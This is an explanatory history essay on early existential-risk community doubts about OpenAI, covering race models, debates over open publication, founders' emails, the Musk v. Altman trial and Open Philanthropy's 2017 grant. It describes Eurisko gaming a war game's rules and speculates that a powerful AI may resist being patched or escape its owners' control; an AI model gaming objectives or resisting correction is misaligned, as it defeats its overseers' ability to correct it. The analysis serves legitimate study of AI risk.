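# Early doubts in the existential-risk community about safety-branded AGI labs, 2015–2021

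## The existential-risk community and its fear of a race to AGI before OpenAI

The existential-risk community is a loose network of people who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Most belong to two overlapping groups: rationalists, who study how to reason well, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Between 2015 and 2021, some members argued that safety-branded AI labs were bringing the danger closer. OpenAI, which launched in December 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, both built frontier AI and gave safety as a main reason for existing. Most of the ideas behind the criticism were older than either company.

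The community's oldest institution is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI thus set out to build such a system, and only later turned to studying how one might go wrong. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI where much of the later argument took place.

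The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the community's worries to a wide public. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, noted that FHI shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the effective altruists, was interviewing researchers about AI risk by 2015 and made the subject a funding priority in 2016.

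### Alignment, capabilities and hard takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, which Bostrom called the control problem. Khatchadourian gives the early example of Eurisko, a program that taught itself a naval war game and won a national tournament in 1981 with a fleet of thousands of tiny, immobile ships that served as cannon fodder. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged vessels. The program met its objective in ways no human player had thought to forbid. Bostrom feared that a far more capable system, with access to the internet and an equally simple goal, would treat human beings as no less expendable than Eurisko's ships.

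Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Bostrom expected alignment to take longer to solve than AI itself. If he was right, anything that speeds up capabilities without advancing alignment makes the outcome worse, even when the people doing it mean well.

A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to superhuman AI too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. It could happen if an AI repeatedly improved its own design, using the intelligence gained each time to make the next improvement. Bostrom also described a route that begins with slow progress. Researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, without anyone raising an alarm. The next step, to genius, could then be very short, since the brains of an idiot and a genius are almost identical. For someone who expects a hard takeoff, the first project to get there may settle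 the future for everybody, with no chance to add precautions afterwards.

### DeepMind's position in 2015

DeepMind, a London company whose stated aim was general intelligence, looked most likely to get there first. In 2013 it showed a system that learned seven Atari games with no instruction except to raise its score, and that played three of them better than people. Google bought the company soon afterwards, reportedly for $500 million. By comparison, Elon Musk's pledge to academic AI safety research, which Bostrom's circle regarded as a breakthrough, was $10 million.

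DeepMind had asked, as conditions of its sale, that its work never be used for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to its goal. By late 2015, according to Khatchadourian, the company had more than a hundred employees with doctorates. Its chief founder, Demis Hassabis, called it an "Apollo Program" for intelligence. In October 2016, when a reporter asked Bostrom who was leading for Business Insider's *Google DeepMind is winning the race to develop human-level artificial intelligence*, he immediately named DeepMind.

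The attitude at FHI toward DeepMind's lead was fairly warm. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, told Khatchadourian, "We are happy that they are among the most likely to do it," because DeepMind's people recognised there were problems. Others drew the opposite conclusion. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that if AI was going to come anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message, which treats Google's lead as a reason to start a competitor, and the existential-risk community already had a theory about the effect of adding one.

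### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page FHI report, modeled the worry using game theory. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever levels of safety the other teams chose.

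The result also depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Teams therefore don't care who wins when enmity is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, there is full enmity between them, and the two contenders have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader starts with a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.4. The weaker team can then win by cutting its own safety to 0.09, which raises its score to 0.41. Its AI would have a 91% chance of causing disaster, but the team prefers that gamble because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader has to respond by cutting safety too. The process stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, exactly its lead in capability, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. The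 weaker team would now have to abandon all precautions just to tie, and it values certain disaster no more than defeat. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If a third team with a capability of 0.7 joins, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls with it, and the risk rises to 90%. The newcomer raises the risk by being close behind the leader, even though it does not win and need not be reckless.

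For other levels of enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for the same two teams and for three possible newcomers.

| Capabilities | Lead | Risk at full enmity | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.8, 0.5 and a newcomer at 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.8, 0.5 and a newcomer at 0.7 | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
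| 0.8, 0.5 and a newcomer at 1.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

A newcomer that trails the field does not change the risk, and one that overtakes the leader by a wide enough margin reduces it. The founder of a safety-branded lab could take some comfort from this, but only if they planned to win by that much. The percentages are not forecasts, since the units of capability are arbitrary, but the finding that a closer race is more dangerous still applies.

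Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between zero and an upper limit, *μ*, which expresses how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, their formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five when capabilities are known. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls to 50% and 80%. They called it surprising that ignorance is safer.

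More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can lower the risk slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, the risk is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. The race was already fairly safe in this case, and the report still advised building trust between teams and encouraging groups to merge.

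In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a two-year lead could take the six months and stay ahead, but one whose rivals were a few weeks behind would lose the lead to a rival that chose not to wait. Any safety measure that makes the system slower or weaker would also put a developer at a disadvantage in a close race.

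### Assumptions and omissions

Some of the model's assumptions were disputed before OpenAI existed. In March 2015 a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book reached his chapter on collaboration, which uses the same race argument. The group's post for that week, *Superintelligence 28*, includes a critique by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. He was not sure that safety and capability conflict at all. Customers might reward careful firms, and AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He also noted that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve quickly once it nears human level. If progress is slow and difficult, people have time to notice mistakes and less reason to take extreme measures.

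One commenter replied that cases where the incentives already favour safety do not need attention. That seems a fair answer about where to put effort, but a weaker one about whether a particular new lab will do harm, which depends a good deal on whether the incentives do favour safety.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions a different assumption. She argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish developer, so people may be racing in a situation that doesn't reward it. In the terms of the 2013 model, this amounts to doubting that the prize is worth the risk.

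The model has larger gaps, though, when used to judge a safety-branded lab. It gives every team the same values and the same enmity, so a newcomer with better motives cannot behave differently. No team produces safety research that the others could use. The model also doesn't account for where a new team's capability comes from, whereas a real lab hires researchers, quite possibly from the leader. It therefore leaves out the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the lab not existed. Defenders of OpenAI would spend much of the next six years arguing about these points.

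One such defence existed in outline by the spring of 2015. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom considered the effect of adding a hundred talented people to AI safety and another hundred to AI development. He judged the net effect substantially positive, even if faster AI was bad in itself, because the safety field was so much smaller that the extra people would increase its research capacity enormously, while increasing AI development's only moderately. The argument relies on equal numbers, so it applies much less to a lab that hires ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. It also assumes that the hundred developers do not start a new contender at the front of the race.

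A commenter in the LessWrong reading group suggested that people concerned about AI safety start a company to write safety-critical software, "say for piloting killer drones", so that an experienced team would be ready when friendly AI became possible.

The race argument was well worked out by 2015, but few people in the existential-risk community specialised in it. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, observed that effective altruists had historically paid less attention to how powerful actors would respond to AI than to other parts of the problem.

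### Three charges, and what counts as evidence

Critics made three main charges against safety-branded labs, often together. The racing charge is that a lab adds competition, which makes AI arrive sooner or makes developers less careful. This is the only charge the 2013 model addresses. The diversion charge is that a lab draws money, talent and the name "AI safety" away from work on alignment, which it could do without speeding up AI. The misrepresentation charge is that a lab presents itself as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. In 2022 a writer on LessWrong proposed the word "safetywashing" for something close to this.

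Bostrom also voiced early versions of the concerns about diversion and misrepresentation in 2015, though he directed neither at a lab. He told Khatchadourian he feared that the new interest in near-term problems such as privacy and unemployment "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term". In the May conversation with Open Philanthropy, he said newcomers with fresh ideas would be more useful than established researchers who "rebrand their long-standing work as AI safety research".

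A doubt written down at the time is better evidence than one recalled later. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it became one of the best-known companies in the world, and both sceptics and former supporters then had good reason to remember having had doubts. A dated post shows what the writer believed before the outcome was known, including the parts that turned out wrong. Recollections can still fill gaps, particularly when they are specific or go against the speaker's interest.

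Altman's message to Musk is good evidence of what Altman thought in May 2015, but it became public only years later, so it played no part in the debate at the time. A thin public record also doesn't prove that few people had doubts. *AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that publicly describing AI as a winner-take-all contest may itself be hazardous. Anyone who believed that had a reason to discuss the worry only in private.

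## OpenAI's founding and the objection to open AI, 2015–2017

On 11 December 2015 Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced OpenAI, a nonprofit AI research company with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, was research director, and Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. They wrote that their goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without any need to earn a return for investors (OpenAI, 2015). They also wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that it was hard to predict when it would arrive. When it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would become one.

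OpenAI's founders promised a good deal of openness, though less than the name suggests. OpenAI would "strongly encourage" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. On launch day the founders wrote that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, reproduced that wording, and MIRI quoted it the same day. The sentence on OpenAI's own site now ends "as possible", without "safely".

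The founders also announced that donors had committed $1 billion and that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk had suggested the figure three weeks earlier because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

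Six days after OpenAI's launch, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quoted at length an interview in which Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy why they wanted AI in many hands. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few, especially if each was an extension of some person's will. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone rather than only by Google. Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together hold the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be far more dangerous, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

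This is mainly an argument about power. It treats AI as something people will own and use, so the danger depends on who those people are. The existential-risk community worried at least as much about an AI that nobody could control.

### First reactions from MIRI and LessWrong

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, welcomed the new lab within hours. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), he wrote that he had talked with Altman and Brockman while they put the team together and that they had shown a keen interest in making AI's impact positive. He looked forward to working with them and was optimistic that OpenAI would produce "promising new AI alignment research in addition to AI capabilities research". In the same post he celebrated a ten-year, $15 million grant for a new research centre at Cambridge; OpenAI's announced funding was more than sixty times as large.

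In November 2021 Soares struck out the optimistic sentence and added a note. He wrote that, as far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015 but had expressed only the optimism. He also explained that he had meant OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation that might do a good amount of alignment research as well, but readers could think he was hoping for more of both. His recollection six years later is weak evidence of how pessimistic he had been, though it went against his interest to admit that he had given readers a misleading picture. The public record of 2015 probably understates the doubts people had, at least among those who hoped to work with OpenAI. Yudkowsky's severe public criticism of the launch also came years later.

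LessWrong readers were blunter. One doubted that giving away deep learning research would speed up work on friendly AI relative to AI in general, and suspected the strategy might backfire. Another thought MIRI was trying to make strong AI safe while OpenAI was trying to make it arrive sooner. Both readers were making the racing charge. A third made an early form of the diversion charge, complaining that a large sum had gone in the name of safety to a project that had not yet earned confidence, while MIRI's winter fundraiser was collecting small donations. Several people compared the plan to handing out biological weapons or nuclear reactors, and one had already increased their donations to MIRI.

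OpenAI had defenders in the same discussion. One argued that if a shortage of talent rather than money was holding deep learning back, a well-funded new lab could speed it up only by connecting researchers better, and that connections with MIRI might help safety even more. Another thought that many slightly superhuman AIs would be better than one, unless a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. A third pointed out that a permissive software licence would not oblige OpenAI to keep publishing if that later seemed unwise.

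Critics publicly made the racing and diversion charges from the start, but only in brief forum remarks, and they did not work out when openness would help or hurt.

### Alexander's argument

Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, had a large following among rationalists, objected to open AI in an essay on 17 December. It begins with a parable set in the 1920s, in which elites worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, but a badly made one destroys a hemisphere. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

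Alexander thought Musk and Altman had prepared for the wrong threat. If Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligent AI well enough to use it, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any usable control would be more than humanity had a right to expect. He was more concerned about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first and doesn't worry about safety. Dr. Amoral's rival, Dr. Good, will keep testing an AI until confident in it.

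Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time, much as the less careful team gains speed in the 2013 race model. People worried about AI had hoped the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair in Dr. Good's favor. Open publication removes that advantage. Dr. Good's team discovers the principles of AI and publishes them, but builds nothing until it has done the safety work. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them on a supercomputer, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everybody.

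Altman's reply to Levy doesn't answer this objection, because other AIs can restrain a dangerous one only if they already exist, are about as strong, and do what their owners want.

Whether this makes openness a mistake depends on how fast AI progresses. Alexander granted that if AI moves slowly from below human level to above it, there will be many AIs of similar ability, people can adjust them until they cooperate, and it will matter a great deal who owns them. OpenAI's plan makes most sense in that case. In a hard takeoff, owners would lose control of their AIs almost as soon as the AIs became useful, so spreading ownership widely would be pointless.

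Alexander gave two main reasons to expect a hard takeoff. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, he wrote, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The last improvements also seem to have been crude, such as a larger brain. The birth canal limits the size of human brains, but computers have no such limit, so researchers who understood a cow-level mind might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many again. Both arguments are analogies, and the second assumes that the hardware for that tenfold increase is available.

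A hard takeoff is worse because AI is hard to control. Even after years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google can patch such errors, but a system more powerful than its makers may resist being patched. Its makers would have to find its faults while it was still weak, but good behaviour in a system as intelligent as a cow is poor evidence that it will behave well once it is smarter than humans. Finding the faults therefore takes long and careful testing, which Dr. Amoral will skip once he has the program.

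Alexander then went through the harms that openness might prevent and found each of them too small to justify the risk:

- A single company might dominate AI, but people had feared the same of Microsoft until Apple and Google overtook it.
- The rich might get better AIs, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and companies give away very complex products.
- A company might grow dangerously powerful, but governments tend to notice and respond.
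- A company might overpower the government before it could respond, but that would require a hard takeoff. If the AI still obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil would become a real threat after all, and OpenAI should not be giving him its research.
- Google might secretly take over the world, which Alexander thought bad but not comparable to human extinction.

The two conditions, speed and control, give four cases.

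| | AI stays controllable | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness helps to prevent a monopoly, though markets and governments might do so anyway | Barely discussed; Alexander expects people to have time to correct mistakes |
| **Hard takeoff** | A malicious owner could overpower everyone, so sharing is unwise | A careless developer uses the shared work first, and the result may be extinction |

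The top right-hand case is a weakness because an AI could improve slowly and still be hard to align, and more people able to study it might then help. Alexander's weighing of harms also depends on numbers he doesn't give. If extinction is ten times as bad as permanent tyranny, for instance, openness is worth having only if it lowers the chance of tyranny by more than ten percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of extinction. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely and tyranny quite likely could accept his reasoning and still side with Musk.

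He objected to open publication, not to OpenAI's existence, so a decision to stop publishing would have answered most of his objections. He turned to the race itself only at the end. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying, with several careless teams moving faster than anyone had expected. Since Musk and others behind OpenAI took AI risk seriously, he read the project as an act of desperation, a gamble by a Dr. Good who needed to get ahead to do any safety research at all. He did not suggest that their concern was insincere, and he hoped they would not skimp on safety and would have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

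### How the essay's wording changed

FLI reprinted Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* under its original date, but the reprint differs in many places from the blog's current text. FLI's version appears to be older, because the first reader comment on the blog repeats a sentence about H. G. Wells that is now found in full only in FLI's copy.

| Subject | FLI's copy | Current text |
|---|---|---|
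| Whether AI will develop slowly and controllably | "I think we live in a different world" | Asks what follows if it does not |
| Whether powerful AIs will be usable | Most people thinking about AI risk see a very good chance that they won't be | No such statement |
| OpenAI's strategy in a hard takeoff | "looks a lot more problematic" | "stops being useful" |
| Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons | AIs are "more dangerous than nukes" | AIs are "potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
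| Alexander's feelings about the situation | "terrified" | "scared" |

Most of these changes soften the essay, and the first is the most important. In FLI's copy, Alexander said he believed that AI would advance very quickly and very dangerously, and would be hard to control without preparation. In the current text, he poses the same possibility as a question to the reader. The change to the line about strategy makes it harsher, turning a criticism into a dismissal. The argument is the same in both versions, but someone who read only the current text would think Alexander was less committed to the hard-takeoff view in December 2015 than he was.

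### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

Alexander wrote about openness as a single policy. Bostrom's paper on openness, published in 2017 but already cited by August 2016, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A lab can be open about some of these and not others. When Bostrom used the word without qualification, he meant releasing all relevant code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

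He favoured openness in the short term. Code and algorithms are easy to copy, so releasing them lets more people use existing techniques. He thought that if one lab published more of its basic research than its commercial interest required, AI would probably advance somewhat faster and society would benefit. The immediate effect would be small, because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's early papers did much harm by themselves, so the important part of the dispute is the promise about future, more powerful systems.

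Bostrom asked how openness would affect, in the long term, the control problem and what he called the political problem of getting those who control advanced AI to use it for the common good. Musk and Altman had talked to Levy mostly about the political problem.

Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. A general move toward openness may also help safety researchers less than it helps everyone else, because they would probably publish most of their work anyway. Bostrom also gave reasons to welcome faster progress. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, which matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about those now alive and expects superintelligence to save lives. An earlier superintelligence might also prevent catastrophes from other technologies. He considered all these effects fairly weak because he did not expect a little more openness to change the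 speed of AI progress much.

He worried more about the effect on competition. When all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the front. The leader's smaller margin leaves it less room for the delays and handicaps that safety may require. In a large enough field, at least one team would probably go ahead without safeguards.

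He partly agreed with Musk on the political problem, since openness makes a large lead harder to obtain and so makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But openness could also help a small group to win. Under complete secrecy each developer has to make every discovery alone, which gives large organisations an advantage more than proportional to their size. When everyone shares, a small team may need to add only the last idea. If a team's chance of winning rose with the square of its size under secrecy but in proportion to its size under openness, ten people competing with a hundred would face odds of 1 to 100 under secrecy and 1 to 10 under openness. The small team's victory would be most dramatic if there were a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of computing power that a new algorithm could use at once.

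He also did not trust many AIs to keep one another in check. Competition among humans, he observed, did little to help the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Sharing code also makes it more likely that all the AIs will have the same flaw. And if a balance among several AIs did make the world safer, a single developer might be better able to create it.

Bostrom's conclusion was therefore mixed. Openness about safety methods and goals looked good to him in both the short and the long term, as did letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. But openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to develop AI more competitive. OpenAI's launch announcement had promised papers, code and patents, which mostly fall under this second kind of openness.

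### The case for transparency, and a compromise

Bill Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander directly that March in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was promoting a petition for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. The petition also called for open-source AI.

He first argued against a hard takeoff. The first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions possess, he argued, and the system that won the race would already use that power fairly efficiently, so neither the hardware nor the efficiency could then grow explosively. An AI would also have to acquire knowledge by interacting with the world, he added, which takes time. He also responded to the idea of multiplying the number of neurons by ten. Across mammals whose brains differ ten-thousandfold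 in volume, the number of steps needed to get from one part of the network to another stays at about 2.6, but only because larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI resembles brains in this respect, each increase in size will be harder than Alexander supposed.

Hibbard conceded that open source might help a Dr. Evil or a Dr. Amoral. He expected governments to detect such projects by the resources they used and to stop them, provided the public overwhelmingly opposed secret AI. His argument also depends on governments being able to find a project in time and being willing to shut it down, even when the project is their own.

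His reasons for wanting openness were different from OpenAI's. He did not expect many AIs of roughly equal power, even in a slow takeoff. The first ones would make money that would buy more intelligence, latecomers would fall behind, and a few large AIs would shape the world. He most feared that their owners would use them to manipulate people through conversation, as an extension of online advertising. He thought only a public that could see what the systems were for could resist, and he doubted that regulation alone would work because companies might capture the regulators. As an example of what secrecy allows, he cited Volkswagen, whose emissions software did not do what the company said it did.

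Hibbard asked, "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" This seems to be his best point against Alexander, whose argument for secrecy depends on a careful, trustworthy team. Outsiders can't check how careful a lab is if it works in private. Hibbard was not accusing any particular lab, but later critics would raise the same problem in the misrepresentation charge.

In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of FLI, looked for a position between complete openness and complete secrecy, both of which she thought seemed really bad. She reported that the AI safety community disagreed about openness. Following Bostrom, she separated strategic information, such as goals, timelines and the membership of ethics boards, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She accepted his view that sharing strategic information is probably beneficial, then subdivided technical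 information.

She argued that papers and data are less dangerous than code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description of it. Releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anybody with enough computing power could run it and it might be impossible to shut down, but releasing none would be impractical because researchers want recognition and need to reproduce one another's results. She proposed publishing the code for the objective function, which specifies the system's goal, so that the public could judge that goal. The optimisation code, which determines how the system pursues the goal, would be withheld so that the public could not build the system.

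This would partly address Hibbard's worry about Dr. Good, but only if the system's goal is written in separate, readable code. An outsider would also have to trust that the published objective was the real one. Krakovna admitted that verifying what a company shares is difficult, but suggested that the leading AI companies agree on joint guidelines anyway, since there was little to lose by writing them.

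### What the founders wrote in private

These writers were all responding to OpenAI's public statements, but the founders' private plans were more cautious. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan for the project he had suggested in May, and said he expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep closed, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In October he proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes that exchange among the exhibits from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. On 20 November Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that employment contracts would refer to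 the rule.

Three weeks before the launch, Altman was planning a process much like the one Alexander would soon hope for. He did not mention it in his answer to Levy, telling him that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

The essay reached the founders on 2 January 2016, when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link and asked for his counter-arguments. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". Musk passed the message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman. Hassabis was not neutral, since OpenAI existed largely to compete with him. OpenAI blacked out his name when it published the message, but Internal Tech Emails (2026) later printed the version from the court record, which identifies him.

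Sutskever replied to the three of them the same day. He accurately summarised the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute it. He wrote that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

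Sutskever thus accepted Alexander's conclusion for the case Alexander feared most, and proposed that OpenAI become closed later. This would keep the finished system away from Dr. Amoral, but it works less well against the rest of the objection. In a hard takeoff there may be no clear sign that it is time to close, and Sutskever didn't say how OpenAI would recognise the moment. Whatever OpenAI has published by then will also have helped its rivals to keep up.

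The remark about recruitment matches Bostrom's account of why labs publish. Bostrom wrote that talented researchers prefer employers who let them build a reputation, which gives a lab a reason for openness apart from any concern for the general good. Musk had also told Altman on 8 December that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. They were discussing two drafts of its opening, neither of which mentioned safety.

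In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that this seemed best in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits of its research in every case. Musk approved the answer. By the time the company had sixty staff, OpenAI was describing its mission as building safe AGI and distributing the benefits as widely as possible, whereas in its launch announcement it had written of distributing AI itself. It would therefore be too much to conclude that the founders kept their real policy secret. Brockman and Sutskever both distinguished sharing the benefits from sharing the research, but only Sutskever, in private, gave recruitment as a reason for being open in the meantime.

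The emails are also relevant to the racing charge. In November 2015, Brockman told Musk that he wanted to enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. On launch day, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. By February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world, and that he wanted a high sense of urgency.

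DeepMind had bid for one of the founding researchers and Facebook for another, and OpenAI was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow from Google. Those offers suggest that without OpenAI, these researchers would very likely have done capabilities research elsewhere, as the LessWrong reader who stressed the shortage of talent would have predicted. In that sense OpenAI added little to the total amount of such research. But it moved researchers from the leading companies to a new competitor, which is how a newcomer narrows the leader's margin in the race model. Musk seems to have been uneasy about where this might lead. In April 2016, when he asked the head of the chipmaker Nvidia for an early supercomputer, he described OpenAI's aim as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

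### Openness in the Musk v. Altman trial

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and later sued, alleging among other things that it had abandoned its founding mission. OpenAI first released Sutskever's email in a March 2024 post as part of its defence. In the post's main text, OpenAI quoted the email up to "not share the science" and left out the parenthesis about recruitment that immediately follows.

The case went to a jury in the spring of 2026. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jurors that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Savitt also questioned Musk about his "Yup" and asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced models. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued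 that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology or to prioritize safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Alexander and Bostrom had argued in 2015 and 2016 that openness and safety might conflict.

The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict does not resolve the early doubts, because the judge had told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026).

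OpenAI's defence nevertheless relied on one of the critics' premises. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, Sarah Eddy, another of its lawyers, said in her closing argument that the company removed the open-source aim from its founding certificate in 2022 to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. Alexander had feared that openness would help careless competitors, but a company also has a commercial reason to keep its methods from careful ones.

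## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, with $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) lists the grant's purpose as general support, so OpenAI could spend the money on capabilities research as well as on safety. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. As part of the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

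OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement in response. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, one sixtieth of OpenAI's grant, despite strong reservations about the institute's research agenda. When it renewed its support later in 2017, it raised the amount to $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman pointed out in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI's grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley combined.

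### The case for buying influence

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a lab outside universities and government that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Transformative AI was its term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best met these criteria.

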